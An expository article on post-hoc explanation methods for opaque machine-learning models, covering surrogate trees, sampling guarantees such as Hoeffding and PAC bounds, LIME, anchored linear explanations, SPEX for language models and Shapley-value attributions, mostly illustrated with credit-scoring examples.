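# Statistical methods for explaining opaque machine-learning models, and what they guarantee

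## Opaque models, explanations and guarantees

A machine-learning model is a function, usually written f, that takes input features and returns an output. In consumer lending, the features come from an applicant's credit record and include the share of available credit in use, late payments, the age of the file, and recent applications for credit. The output is an estimated probability of default, and the lender refuses the loan when that estimate is above a cutoff. A training algorithm finds f by searching a large family of functions for one whose outputs fit the records of past borrowers. The lender then checks how well f predicts defaults among borrowers whose records were not used in training.

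Some of the resulting functions are short enough to read. In a traditional credit scorecard, each category of credit use or late payment carries a fixed number of points, and a standard formula (logistic regression) turns the total into a probability. Applicants can look up in the table how many points they lost for a missed payment. Gradient-boosted trees are harder to read. The algorithm builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and f is their sum. Any tree may use several features at once, so it is difficult to gauge what a single feature contributes, as *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) points out. A computer can quickly calculate the predictions of such a function, but nobody can read off the reasons for them, so it is called an *opaque model*, or black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine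 Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also counts proprietary functions as black boxes, since outsiders cannot read a formula that a company keeps secret, even if it is simple.

People usually accept opaque models for their accuracy, but how much more accurate they are is disputed. Logistic regression is still the default in regulated retail lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), which uses a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers by Lessmann and colleagues as its reference point. In that benchmark, models that combine many simpler ones gained 3 to 5 points of AUC, the probability (in percent) that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful features, where she finds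 that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. One of her examples also comes from lending. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a readable two-layer model built for a public challenge and reports that it matched the accuracy of neural networks.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model that beats plain logistic regression may not beat the best readable model. Readable models differ considerably. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen kinds on 216 real datasets and found a consistent ranking for predicting numerical quantities. It also found that the models built to be as sparse as possible took significantly longer to train. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues against any blanket rule because no readable model handles some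 problems adequately. Anyone who uses an opaque model for such a problem needs a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training.

A post-hoc explanation may be local or global. "Late payments did the most to raise this applicant's score" is local, and may not hold for another applicant. "Across all applicants, the model's accuracy depends most on late payments" is global. Some procedures fit a *surrogate model*, a simple model that reproduces the opaque model's outputs. Others return a *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a number meant to represent its share in a prediction. A few look for a set of features that is enough to determine the prediction.

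Rudin argues against explaining opaque models at all. The *fidelity* of an explanation is how closely its predictions agree with the model's on a stated set of inputs. If fidelity were perfect everywhere, she reasons, the explanation would equal the model and the model would be superfluous. Any explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and one that is right for 90% of cases is wrong for the other 10%. This problem is serious for explanations meant to replace f, but less serious for partial statements about it. For example, "The bank's model refuses every applicant with three recent defaults, whatever else is on file" could be exactly true of f while leaving nearly all of f undescribed.

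### Claims about the model and claims about the world

An explanation method examines the model f. It can show that f assigns more risk to applicants with high card balances, but this is evidence that people with high balances default more often only to the extent that f has captured how borrowers behave. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of the controversy over explanation methods to confusion between auditing a model and learning about the phenomenon it models. An auditor wants to know what the model does, even with unrealistic inputs, while a scientist has no use for quirks of the model that correspond to nothing outside it. Explanation methods give the scientist only associations, and causal conclusions need further assumptions.

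The two jobs can call for different calculations on the same model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a refused loan applicant, who needs to know which features the bank's model uses, with a cancer biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response. The biologist wants to credit every informative gene, including any that this particular model left out because it used a correlated gene instead.

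Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, separate a feature's share in a credit score from the information it adds about default. Suppose that 10% of applicants who match a given applicant on everything except revolving credit (card balances and limits) default, and that this applicant's probability of default is 20% once the lender also considers revolving credit. The odds of default rise from one to nine to one to four, a factor of 2.25, and the natural logarithm of that factor, about 0.81, measures the added evidence. The feature's share in the score may be quite different. Late payments, credit inquiries and card balances all reflect financial stress, so the balances may add little information to the other two even when they contribute heavily to a refusal.

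### Explanations as statistics of a function

A statistic summarizes something large in a few numbers, as the mean does for a distribution of incomes. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, propose seeing explanations the same way. Their *statistic of a function* is a rule F that takes a function f, a probability distribution D over inputs and a particular input x, and returns a short list of numbers F(f, D, x). For a loan model, D might describe all applicants or only the approved ones, and x is the applicant at hand. The definition covers the slope of f at x, Shapley values (a way of dividing a prediction among its features) and the nearest input that would get a different decision. It also covers the error rate and the usual measures of fairness, which few people would call explanations.

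The class is deliberately broad, so membership does not show that a statistic is useful. Someone still has to show that it helps answer a question a person might ask. For Bordt and colleagues, a statistic has an *interpretation* if it formalizes an intuitive concept and the relation between the two is clear. The nearest input with a different decision has an interpretation because it shows what would have to change, though only for one applicant. They argue that feature attributions do not have one. Many methods are meant to show which features are important to a prediction, but they often give very different results for the same prediction, so they cannot all be formalizing one concept. They contrast this with computability, where several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent, which is a good reason to think that the definitions had captured the idea.

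Disagreement among attribution methods shows that "importance" is ambiguous, but users may still be able to answer one precise question with a particular method, provided they know which question it is.

Bordt and colleagues' favourite comparison is with the *p*-value. *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, by Wasserstein and Lazar, informally defines this as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data "would be equal to or more extreme than its observed value". People often misread a *p*-value of 0.01 as a 1% chance that the tested hypothesis is true, but the calculation assumes the hypothesis from the start. Others mistake a small *p*-value for a sign of a large or important effect, though a tiny effect will produce one if the sample is big enough.

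Training does not stop people from misreading p-values and confidence intervals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including statisticians. In one of those studies, 80% of the people who taught research methods got at least one of six true-or-false questions wrong. If people misread statistics that have agreed definitions and decades of textbooks explaining them, they will probably also misread explanation scores, which have no agreed meaning. Bordt and colleagues list some recorded errors, such as taking a zero attribution to show that a feature is irrelevant, or a zero for a protected characteristic such as race to show that a model is fair. They advise measuring fairness directly, since statistics for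 that purpose exist.

Bordt and colleagues disagree with the main rival view, that a model's explanation should resemble the one a person gives when asked about a decision and should bring the same benefits, including trust. They think the resemblance is superficial and that "trust" is far too broad for any single statistic to formalize. They agree with proponents of that view that the work should begin with questions people really have.

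### Estimates and their errors

In statistics, the *estimand* is the exact quantity a method is meant to measure, such as the share of all applicants for whom a surrogate and the bank's model reach the same decision. The *estimate* is the number computed from a finite sample, such as 92% agreement among the applicants checked.

A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value at a known rate. If analysts compute many 95% intervals in valid applications, about 95% of them will contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that this percentage describes the intervals over the long run, not any single one.

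A *hypothesis test* uses a *p*-value to measure how well the data fit a stated assumption. This is most often a *null hypothesis* that some effect is zero, for example that the model predicts equally well without the file-age feature. A low *p*-value indicates a conflict between the data and the whole set of assumptions behind the test, but Greenland and colleagues point out that it does not identify which assumption is wrong. A high *p*-value does not prove the null hypothesis, because the same data would usually also fit many other hypotheses.

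For yes-or-no quantities there is a guarantee that needs very few assumptions. Let p be the true share of cases in which something holds, and let an analyst observe the share in n cases drawn independently from the same population. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, states that the observed share misses p by more than e with probability at most

2 exp(−2ne²).

Setting this expression equal to the tolerated risk of failure, d, and solving for n gives the required sample size, n = ln(2/d) / (2e²). For an error of at most 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, e and d are both 0.05, so n = 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8, and 738 cases are enough. For 10 points at 90% confidence, e and d are both 0.1, so n = 2.996 / 0.02 = 149.8, and 150 cases are enough. If the surrogate agreed with the bank's model on 92% of 738 sampled applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the true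 rate of agreement would run from 87% to 97%.

The formula does not depend on f or on the size of the population, so the same 738 cases are enough for a scorecard with ten features or a neural network with a billion parameters, and for a town's applicants or a continent's. Reducing the error from 5 points to 1 at 95% confidence increases the number to 18,445, whereas going from 95% to 99% confidence at 5 points increases it only to 1,060.

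These conditions are easy to break without noticing. The cases must come from the population that the claim is about, so a sample of last year's applicants gives no guarantee for this year's if the economy has changed. The analyst must also choose the explanation before drawing the sample. Someone who tries ten surrogates on the same 738 applicants and reports the best has ten chances to get a high score by luck. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% risk by ten, which raises the required sample to 1,199 cases. The guarantee also covers only average agreement. A surrogate can agree with the model on 92% of applicants and still disagree on most of those near the cutoff, for whom the explanation probably matters most.

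A larger sample also does not correct faults in f. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with a neural network that predicts Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades. They want to estimate pupils' actual average mathematics grade at each level of the grade in Portuguese. Their estimate is subject to two errors. *Estimation error* comes from evaluating the network on limited data, and it shrinks with more data. *Model error* arises because the network differs from the best possible predictor. In this example, model error makes up most of the uncertainty, especially for the few pupils with Portuguese grades below 8 or above 17 out of 20. An interval that covers both errors requires the assumption that the learning algorithm finds the best predictor on average over training sets. This is a strong assumption, and Freiesleben and colleagues concede that nobody can test it.

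### Three questions for a guarantee

A guarantee can therefore answer up to three separate questions about an explanation.

*Is the quantity computed accurately?* The estimand is given, and the only issue is how far the estimate may be from it. Hoeffding's inequality and confidence intervals address this, as do algorithms that compute a quantity exactly.

An explanation with high fidelity closely matches the model's outputs on the inputs that were checked, but it may reach them in a different way. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a surrogate that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

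An explanation supports the conclusion its reader draws only if it narrows down how the model f can behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already shows. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes this precise by considering all the functions that f might be. The prediction for one applicant rules out some of them, and the explanation should rule out more. Whether it usefully does so depends on what the reader already knows about f. For example, the nearest input with a different decision is not informative in the paper's sense if f could be any smooth function, but it becomes informative once the reader knows a limit on how fast f can change.

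Even an accurate and faithful explanation can mislead its reader. Sudjianto and Burakov simulate a credit applicant with a recent serious delinquency who is using 53% of the available revolving credit. When the applicant is compared with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, the delinquency accounts for the largest part of the gap in scores. When the comparison is with passing applicants who have more similar payment histories and use 27% of their credit on average, revolving credit use accounts for the largest part, although the applicant and the model are the same. The official interpretations of Regulation B, the United States rule on credit refusals, accept more than one comparison group, so a lender could defend either answer. An applicant who receives only the first answer could wrongly conclude that the card balances are harmless.

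## Simple models fitted to imitate an opaque one

A lender that cannot interpret its own model can train a simpler one to imitate it. The lender runs the opaque model f on past applicants, then trains a short decision tree or rule list g to predict f's outputs, ignoring who defaulted. This g is called a *global surrogate* because it is meant to approximate f for all applicants. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite TREPAN as an early example. Craven and Shavlik published this method in 1995 to turn neural networks into decision trees.

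A surrogate is fitted to match f's output, not the true outcome, so a good surrogate repeats f's mistakes. A tree that predicted defaults better than f would be a worse surrogate. Using f's output as the target also makes labels easy to get. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, but can get f's output for 100,000 applications in minutes. Realistic applications from the population that the explanation is supposed to cover remain scarce.

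Fidelity measured on the applicants used to train g is biased upward, because the algorithm chose g to fit them. Testing g on fresh applicants avoids this bias, and Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 of them for a 5-point margin.

### A guarantee without fresh data

Learning theory offers a bound that can be computed from the training sample itself. Suppose the analyst fixes a finite class H of candidate surrogates before seeing any data, then draws m applicants at random, labels them with f, and finds a candidate that agrees with f on every one. This candidate may be a poor copy of f that matched it on the sample by chance.

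Call a candidate bad if it disagrees with f on more than a share e of the population. The chance that a bad candidate agrees with f on one random applicant is below 1 − e, so the chance that it agrees on all m is below (1 − e)^m, which is at most exp(−em). H contains at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| exp(−em). Setting this equal to the tolerated risk d and solving for m gives

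m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e.

If H is the set of all trees that some fixed notation can write in 20 bits, then |H| = 2^20, or about a million, and ln|H| is 13.863. With e = d = 0.05, ln(1/d) is 2.996. The sum of the two logarithms divided by 0.05 is 337.2, so 338 applicants are enough. With 95% confidence, every tree in H that matches f on all 338 applicants disagrees with f on at most 5% of the population.

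A guarantee that covers any of a million trees needs only 338 applicants, while Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 to assess one tree, because perfect agreement is very informative. A single tree chosen in advance would need only 60 applicants if it matched f on all of them, and the freedom to pick from a million accounts for the other 278. Doubling the size of H adds only about 14 more.

The bound applies only to a tree that matches f on all the sampled applicants. It doesn't guarantee that H contains such a tree, and a small tree will seldom match a large model that well. If the analyst wants to estimate the fidelity of every candidate to within 5 points, however high or low it is, Hoeffding's inequality applied to the whole class requires 3,511 applicants. It usually takes fewer applicants to fit the tree on whatever data are at hand and then test only the chosen tree on 738 fresh cases.

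*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) extends the bound to surrogates that get up to k of the sampled inputs wrong. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"; d governs the "probably" and e the "approximately".) When k is zero, the paper's formula gives too small a sample, 278 applicants instead of 338 in the example above, so the standard bound is the safe one to use. The error arises because one step of the proof relies on e being at least as large as each of its powers e^j, which is false for j = 0, where the power equals 1.

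Their experiment used such trees to imitate four language models of the BERT family, which fill in a missing word. Each sentence said that somebody was born in some period and place and had some occupation. The missing word was the pronoun, and the tree had to predict whether the model would choose "she" or "he". Trees with 18 splits reproduced every answer in the training samples for all four models. The trees put occupation above birthplace and period, and the rule that a nurse is "she" made up half of the common rules the researchers extracted.

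The guarantee was modest, at most 20% disagreement with 90% confidence, and it was unnecessary. Five periods, nine places and eight occupations make only 360 sentences, while the bound required between 124 and 546 random draws, depending on the tree size and the errors allowed. Anyone able to label 546 sentences could label all 360 instead and report the exact fidelity. Sampling bounds are useful when a model has too many possible inputs to list, as nearly every model that people want explained does.

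### Exact copies and the limits of small trees

An analyst can imitate a random forest or a boosted-tree model without sampling. Such a model's answer depends only on whether features lie above or below certain thresholds. These thresholds divide the space of applicants into boxes, and the model gives the same answer everywhere inside a box. Vidal and Ferry describe "born-again trees", which Vidal introduced with Schiffer in 2020. The algorithm that builds them uses dynamic programming, which solves small regions of boxes and combines the solutions, to find the smallest single tree that gives the ensemble's answer on every possible input.

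Unlike the guarantee in the last section, this one does not depend on e, d or a population, so it still holds if a change in the economy changes who applies. The drawback is computing time. Even deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on all cases.

The smallest exact tree may also be far too big to read. Suppose an ensemble has 21 trees, each of which applies one yes-or-no test to a different feature, and the majority decides. That model is easy to understand. But a single tree that always gives the same answer as the ensemble must keep testing features until one side has eleven votes, and the smallest such tree has 705,432 leaves.

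Two compromises keep part of the exactness. The first requires the tree to match the ensemble only in regions where data occur, so the tree need not cover impossible applicants. The second keeps the ensemble but makes it smaller. Emine and colleagues' 2025 method drops and reweights trees, searches for an input on which the old and new ensembles disagree, adds that input as a constraint, and repeats until no such input exists.

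In the voting example, the function is simple and trees are a poor language for it. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, prove a general result about when this happens. They fix a yes-or-no function c to imitate, such as a network's decision to refuse, and a class of simple questions that a tree may ask. They measure a tree's complexity by its depth, the largest number of questions on any path. Provided that the class of questions is simple in a technical sense (it has finite VC dimension, which limits how many points the questions can split in every possible way), exactly one of three things is true:

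- For some population and some level of accuracy, no tree built from these questions is good enough, however deep.
- Trees can reach any accuracy on any population, but no formula bounds the depth they need in terms of the accuracy.
- One fixed depth is enough for every population and every level of accuracy.

If any formula bounds the depth in terms of accuracy, a constant does. This is surprising, because one might expect the bound to grow slowly with accuracy for some functions and quickly for others. For richer classes of questions, the third case guarantees only that the depth grows at most with the logarithm of 1/e, and it is not known whether a constant would suffice there too.

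Their example is a tree that must separate points inside a disc in the plane from points outside it. A tree that splits only on vertical lines cannot separate points directly above one another, so no such tree can approximate the disc well. Trees that can split on any straight line can approximate the disc arbitrarily closely, but they need more and more lines as the data crowd towards its edge. If the disc is surrounded by a margin containing no data, a polygon drawn within that margin separates the inside from the outside perfectly with a fixed number of lines.

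The proof has two cases, depending on whether trees of some fixed depth can do slightly better than a coin toss on every population. If they can, a majority vote over a bounded number of them is right everywhere, and stacking these trees makes a single tree of bounded depth. If they cannot, each depth has a population on which no tree of that depth does slightly better than a coin toss, and a suitable mixture of these populations makes every proposed formula fail.

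An ordinary credit rule falls into the middle case. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income exceeds four times the loan payments, and the tree can split on only one feature at a time. The tree has to approximate the rule's slanted boundary with a staircase. If applicants crowd close to the boundary on both sides, a tree of any fixed depth does barely better than guessing. Logistic regression also produces slanted boundaries, so some models that everyone considers readable cannot be imitated by any tree of bounded depth.

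The third case is less reassuring than it sounds. Any function of 42 yes-or-no features meets the definition automatically, because a tree of depth 42 or less can represent it exactly by testing every feature it depends on. A tree of that depth can have more than four trillion leaves. Bressan and colleagues also prove only that suitable trees exist, and leave open how much data or computing it takes to find one.

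### LIME and linear surrogates for one prediction

An applicant who wants to know about one refusal does not need a copy of the whole model. A surrogate that is right about similar applicants might do, and it can be much simpler. The best-known method of this kind is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. For a refused applicant x, it works as follows:

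1. Describe x by simple statements that are true or false, such as "income is in the top quarter" or "the file shows a late payment".
2. Create a few thousand artificial variants z of the applicant by changing some of these at random.
3. Run f on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from x.
5. Choose a handful of statements, and fit a linear model w to f's outputs by weighted least squares.

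The last step is to find coefficients w that make the average of weight × (f(z) − w·z)², plus a penalty for complexity, small. Here w·z is the linear model's prediction for z. The coefficients are the explanation. A large positive coefficient on the late payment means that variants with a late payment tended to get higher risk scores.

LIME's second step draws variants at random, so if two statements are almost equally useful to the linear model, different runs may select different ones. Drawing more variants reduces this kind of instability but doesn't resolve the choice of weights, which has no correct answer. A wider or narrower neighbourhood can change the coefficients even with unlimited samples.

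The same step produces unrealistic applicants. When LIME varies features separately, it can create a 22-year-old with a 25-year-old credit file. No such person appeared in the training data, so f was never trained to give a sensible answer there, but the surrogate is fitted to that answer like any other. A surrogate can therefore have high fidelity on the variants while describing behaviour that no real applicant will encounter.

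Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) set out to give linear surrogates a guarantee. Their version, called a probabilistic linear explanation, has two conditions that LIME does not impose. It must use at most k features, and it must be *anchored*, meaning that its prediction for x equals f(x) exactly. In one of their examples, a model assigns a borrower an interest rate of 8%, and the explanation is that a low debt ratio subtracts 3 percentage points and a short credit history adds 11. Anchoring requires these contributions to sum to the assigned rate.

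They then separate two kinds of error. The *fidelity error* is the surrogate's average squared error over all the variants, on a scale where a wrong yes-or-no answer counts as 1. The *relevance error* is computed only over the variants to which the surrogate gives the same score as x, and measures how far f's answers for them differ from f(x). For a yes-or-no decision, it is the share of these variants that get a different answer from f than x does. Relevance is closer to what an applicant wants to know, because it measures whether people who are like the applicant in the respects the explanation mentions get the same decision. It is also much harder to optimize. For neural networks, Koriche and colleagues prove that finding the best explanation by this measure is harder than the usual NP-hard problems, unless some widely held conjectures about computation are false.

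Their guarantee gets around this by showing that low fidelity error implies low relevance error. Each feature of a variant stays as it was in x with probability 1/(1 + s), where s = exp(−σ) and the user sets σ to say how local the explanation should be. For any anchored surrogate with at most k features,

relevance error ≤ (1 + s)^k × fidelity error.

Because the surrogate is anchored, it predicts f(x) on the lookalikes, so its error against f there is exactly the relevance error. The lookalikes contribute only part of the total fidelity error, and they include every variant that keeps all k features unchanged. With σ = 1, a feature stays unchanged with probability 0.731, and five features all stay unchanged with probability 0.209. The relevance error is therefore at most 1/0.209, or about 4.8, times the fidelity error.

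A factor of 4.8 can greatly weaken a guarantee. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting people's incomes, the five-feature explanations had a fidelity error of 0.152. Multiplying that by 4.8 bounds the relevance error at 0.73, while the measured relevance error was 0.094. On another dataset, Nomao, the bound exceeds 1 and so gives no information about the relevance error.

The gap in sample sizes is even wider. For an explanation that uses five of 100 features, the theorem requires about 2.9 million variants with an error tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence. For the Adult dataset, with a tolerance of 0.01, the faster of the two proposed algorithms would need around 10^11 variants. In the experiments, the error stopped falling after 1,000 to 5,000 variants. The theoretical numbers are so large because the guarantee must hold for every possible explanation at once and for the worst-case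 f.

An analyst who only wants to certify an existing explanation can avoid most of this computation. They can generate new variants, keep the lookalikes, and count how often f changes its decision. For a yes-or-no model, 738 lookalikes are enough to estimate the relevance error to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. With the settings above, at least one variant in five is a lookalike, and the analyst needs to run f only on the lookalikes.

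Koriche and colleagues compared their method with LIME on 16 datasets, explaining ten predictions of a neural network on each. All methods received the same 5,000 variants and used five features. LIME missed the anchor in all 160 cases. In seven of the 80 yes-or-no cases, it missed by more than 1 on a scale where the two answers are −1 and +1, enough to give the surrogate the wrong answer for the case being explained. LIME sometimes had the lower fidelity error, 0.144 against 0.152 on Adult, because a surrogate without an anchor is freer to fit the other variants. Its relevance error was higher on 15 datasets and tied on the other. It was typically 1.3 times that of Koriche and colleagues' method, and on a credit-approval dataset it was 0.043 against 0.007.

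On the four datasets tested with different sample sizes, the anchored methods did better with 100 variants than LIME did with 100,000. This is good evidence that LIME did worse because it lacks an anchor, not because it had too few variants. It is less clear that users should care, because relevance is the new method's own measure and LIME was not designed to optimize it. The results also vary a great deal between predictions. On Adult, the standard deviation across the ten people was about as large as the average error.

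The new method also flips features independently, so the comparison does not address this other fault of LIME's. The California Housing dataset describes houses by eight numerical attributes. The experiment turned each attribute into four statements, one for each quarter of its range, of which exactly one is true for a real house. Flipping each statement with probability 0.27 leaves exactly one true only 40% of the time. Across all eight attributes, only about three of the 5,000 variants describe a possible house. The guarantee is correct for the distribution used to generate the variants, but almost all the houses in that distribution could not exist. Koriche and colleagues list more realistic sampling as future work and say that their present analysis would no longer hold under it.

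### Surrogates for language models

The same approach works for a language model if the features are pieces of the prompt, such as words, sentences or whole documents. The analyst replaces some of the pieces with blanks, runs the model, and records a number. This is the score for "positive" if the model is classifying a review, or the probability it still assigns to the original answer if it writes text. After many such runs, the analyst fits a surrogate that predicts the number from which pieces were blanked.

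A linear surrogate gives each piece of the input its own coefficient and adds them up, which fails when the effect of one word depends on another. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words individually credit both "never" and "fails" with making the review positive, though each word is negative by itself and they are positive only in combination.

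SPEX (Spectral Explainer) writes the model's output as a *Fourier expansion* over patterns of blanks. Each set of words has a coefficient and a term, which equals +1 if the number of visible words in the set is even and −1 if it is odd. In an idealized version of the example, the output is +1 when "never" and "fails" are both visible or both blank, and −1 when only one is visible. The coefficient for the pair is then 1 and every other coefficient is 0. The best linear surrogate predicts 0 for every pattern, so it explains none of the variation in the output.

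Any function of the blanks has an exact expansion of this kind, but for a prompt of n words the expansion has 2^n coefficients. SPEX relies on the observation that, for language models, nearly all of these coefficients are close to zero and the large ones belong to small sets of words, usually fewer than five. The large ones have to be found without trying every set, because a prompt of 1,000 words has about eight trillion sets of exactly five words.

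SPEX solves this problem with the error-correcting codes used to protect messages on noisy channels. It chooses its patterns of blanks so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred groups, and the sum of each group can be calculated from the model's outputs. Large coefficients are rare, so many groups contain just one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the measurements with the patterns shifted in a planned way. Each shift flips or keeps the sign of a coefficient, depending on which words are in that coefficient's set, so the sequence of signs encodes the set. A standard decoding algorithm can recover the set even if some of the signs are wrong. With the settings in the paper, a prompt of 1,000 words requires about 38,000 runs of the model.

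Kang and colleagues measured fidelity by R² on 10,000 new random patterns of blanks for each prompt. R² is 1 if the surrogate reproduces every output and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. On long inputs from three datasets (film reviews and two sets of reading-comprehension questions), SPEX was up to 20% better than LIME and other methods that score words separately. The models tested were small, a version of BERT and a three-billion-parameter Llama model.

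A random pattern blanks out about half the prompt, so high fidelity means that the surrogate predicts how the model responds to heavily damaged text. The intact prompt, which is the one the user cares about, is only one of the 2^n patterns, and nothing forces SPEX to match the model's output on it. In a second test, closer to the user's question, the researchers removed from the full prompt the few pieces that each surrogate rated most important and measured how much the model's output changed. For inputs of 32 to 63 pieces, removing SPEX's choices changed the output more than removing any rival's on the two reading-comprehension datasets. On the film reviews, SPEX did about as well as methods that examine all pairs.

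They also report that on one of the datasets, the interactions SPEX finds match the sentences human annotators marked as necessary for the answer. This is encouraging but weaker evidence, because a model can reach the right answer from sentences a person would not need.

Tens of thousands of runs for one explanation is a lot when the model is expensive to run. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, reduces the number about tenfold by using another regularity: when a set of three words matters, smaller sets drawn from it usually matter too. It fits gradient-boosted trees, which are good at finding this kind of structure because they build up combinations one split at a time, to the model's outputs on masked prompts. It then extracts the important interactions from the trees. Boosted trees are themselves a standard example of an opaque model, but readers only need the extracted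 interactions. The reported gain in fidelity over methods that score words separately is again around 20%.

### Should the surrogate replace the model?

Rudin objects that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary. This objection is especially strong against global surrogates, because once a small tree is faithful enough to trust, the lender could use it to make decisions instead of the opaque model.

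Arithmetic supports this, because the surrogate's error rate can exceed f's by at most the rate at which they disagree. If a tree matches f on 99% of applicants, using it in place of f loses at most one percentage point of accuracy and gives every applicant the true reason for the decision. At 92% agreement the loss could be as much as eight points, which a lender may well refuse. Rudin's argument holds whenever an exactly equivalent tree is small enough to read, because using that tree loses no accuracy.

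The main reply is that many surrogates could not replace the model. A tree that predicts pronouns from eight occupations could not run a chatbot, but it is useful evidence for someone who suspects the model of bias. Auditors and applicants also usually have no power to replace the model. A local surrogate is even less suitable as a substitute, because it approximates the model only near one applicant, and a million local surrogates, each with different coefficients, would not form a readable model.

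Vidal and Ferry give a second reply, based on accuracy. They accept Rudin's preference for readable models wherever they are available, but hold that in many situations more complex models predict better and people still need explanations of them. More complex models do predict better on images and text. For tables of meaningful features, the advantage has to be shown case by case, and fitting a global surrogate is an easy way to check. For example, if a lender finds a tree with 99% fidelity to its opaque model, it hardly needed the opaque model.

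A *hybrid model* is a middle course, which Vidal and Ferry trace to work by Wang and Lin in 2021. It learns a short set of rules and the region where they apply, and sends only the remaining cases to an opaque model. Applicants inside the region get a reason that is exactly true, because the rules make the decision themselves instead of imitating another model. The lender can also state what share of applicants fall inside the region.

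## Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Applicants often want a breakdown of their score more than a copy of the model. Suppose a bank's model gives the average applicant 20 risk points and gives one applicant 50. A feature attribution divides the extra 30 points among income, late payments, card balances and everything else on the file. This is simple for a scorecard, because the score is a sum of separate terms. But a more complex model may add points for late payments only when card balances are also high. Neither feature produces those points alone, so the attribution needs a rule for dividing them between the two.

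### The Shapley value

The most widely used rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered n players who earn something together and want to divide it fairly. A *value function* v gives the amount v(S) that each group S of players could earn without the others. Let the players arrive one at a time in random order, and pay each of them the amount by which their arrival raises the group's earnings. A player's *Shapley value* is the average payment over all possible orders. In symbols, player i receives

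φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i. The factorials give the share of orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, arrive before i. The difference is what i then adds.

Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions, or axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the payments add up to everything the full group earns.
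- *Symmetry*: two players who would add the same amount to every group receive the same payment.
- *Null player*: a player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- *Linearity*: if the players take part in two games, their payments for the combined game are the sums of their payments for each.

*TopoSHAP* (2026) credits these axioms for the popularity of Shapley values in machine learning. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated a model's features as the players and named the resulting scores SHAP values. They relied on a different theorem, which says that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every group. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley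 explanations* (2025) points out that this theorem is false as stated, and repairs it. A rule that always lets the features arrive in alphabetical order also meets all three conditions, so a further requirement, such as symmetry, is needed to exclude it.

### What a model predicts from some of its features

A game comes with a value function, but a model does not. The function f needs a value for every feature, so "the output when we know only the income" has no meaning until somebody decides how to fill in the rest. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) rates this decision as more important than the choice of a rule for dividing the total. There are three common ways to make it:

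- Take the unknown features from one fixed reference input, the *baseline*.
- Take them from randomly drawn applicants, whatever the known features are, and average f over the draws. This is the *marginal* value function.
- Average f only over applicants who match on the known features. This is the *conditional* value function, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional averages. To simplify the computation, they then assume that the features are independent, which lets them replace the conditional averages with marginal ones. SHAP software may therefore give users marginal values, even though the definition uses conditional averages.

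A small example shows how much this matters. Let f = x1 + 2·x1·x2, where every feature is 0 or 1. The features x1 and x2 are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. A third feature, x3, always equals x1, but f does not use it. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1), for which f is 3.

| Known features | Marginal average of f | Conditional average of f |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| x1 | 2 | 2 |
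| x2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| x3 | 1 | 2 |
| x1, x2 | 3 | 3 |
| x1, x3 | 2 | 2 |
| x2, x3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| all | 3 | 3 |

In the marginal column, x3 never changes the average, so its score is 0. Adding x1 first raises the average from 1 to 2, and x2 then adds another 1. Adding x2 first raises the average by 0.5, and x1 then adds 1.5. Averaging each input's contributions over the two orders gives scores of (1.25, 0.75, 0), which add up to 2, the gap between the prediction of 3 and the original average of 1.

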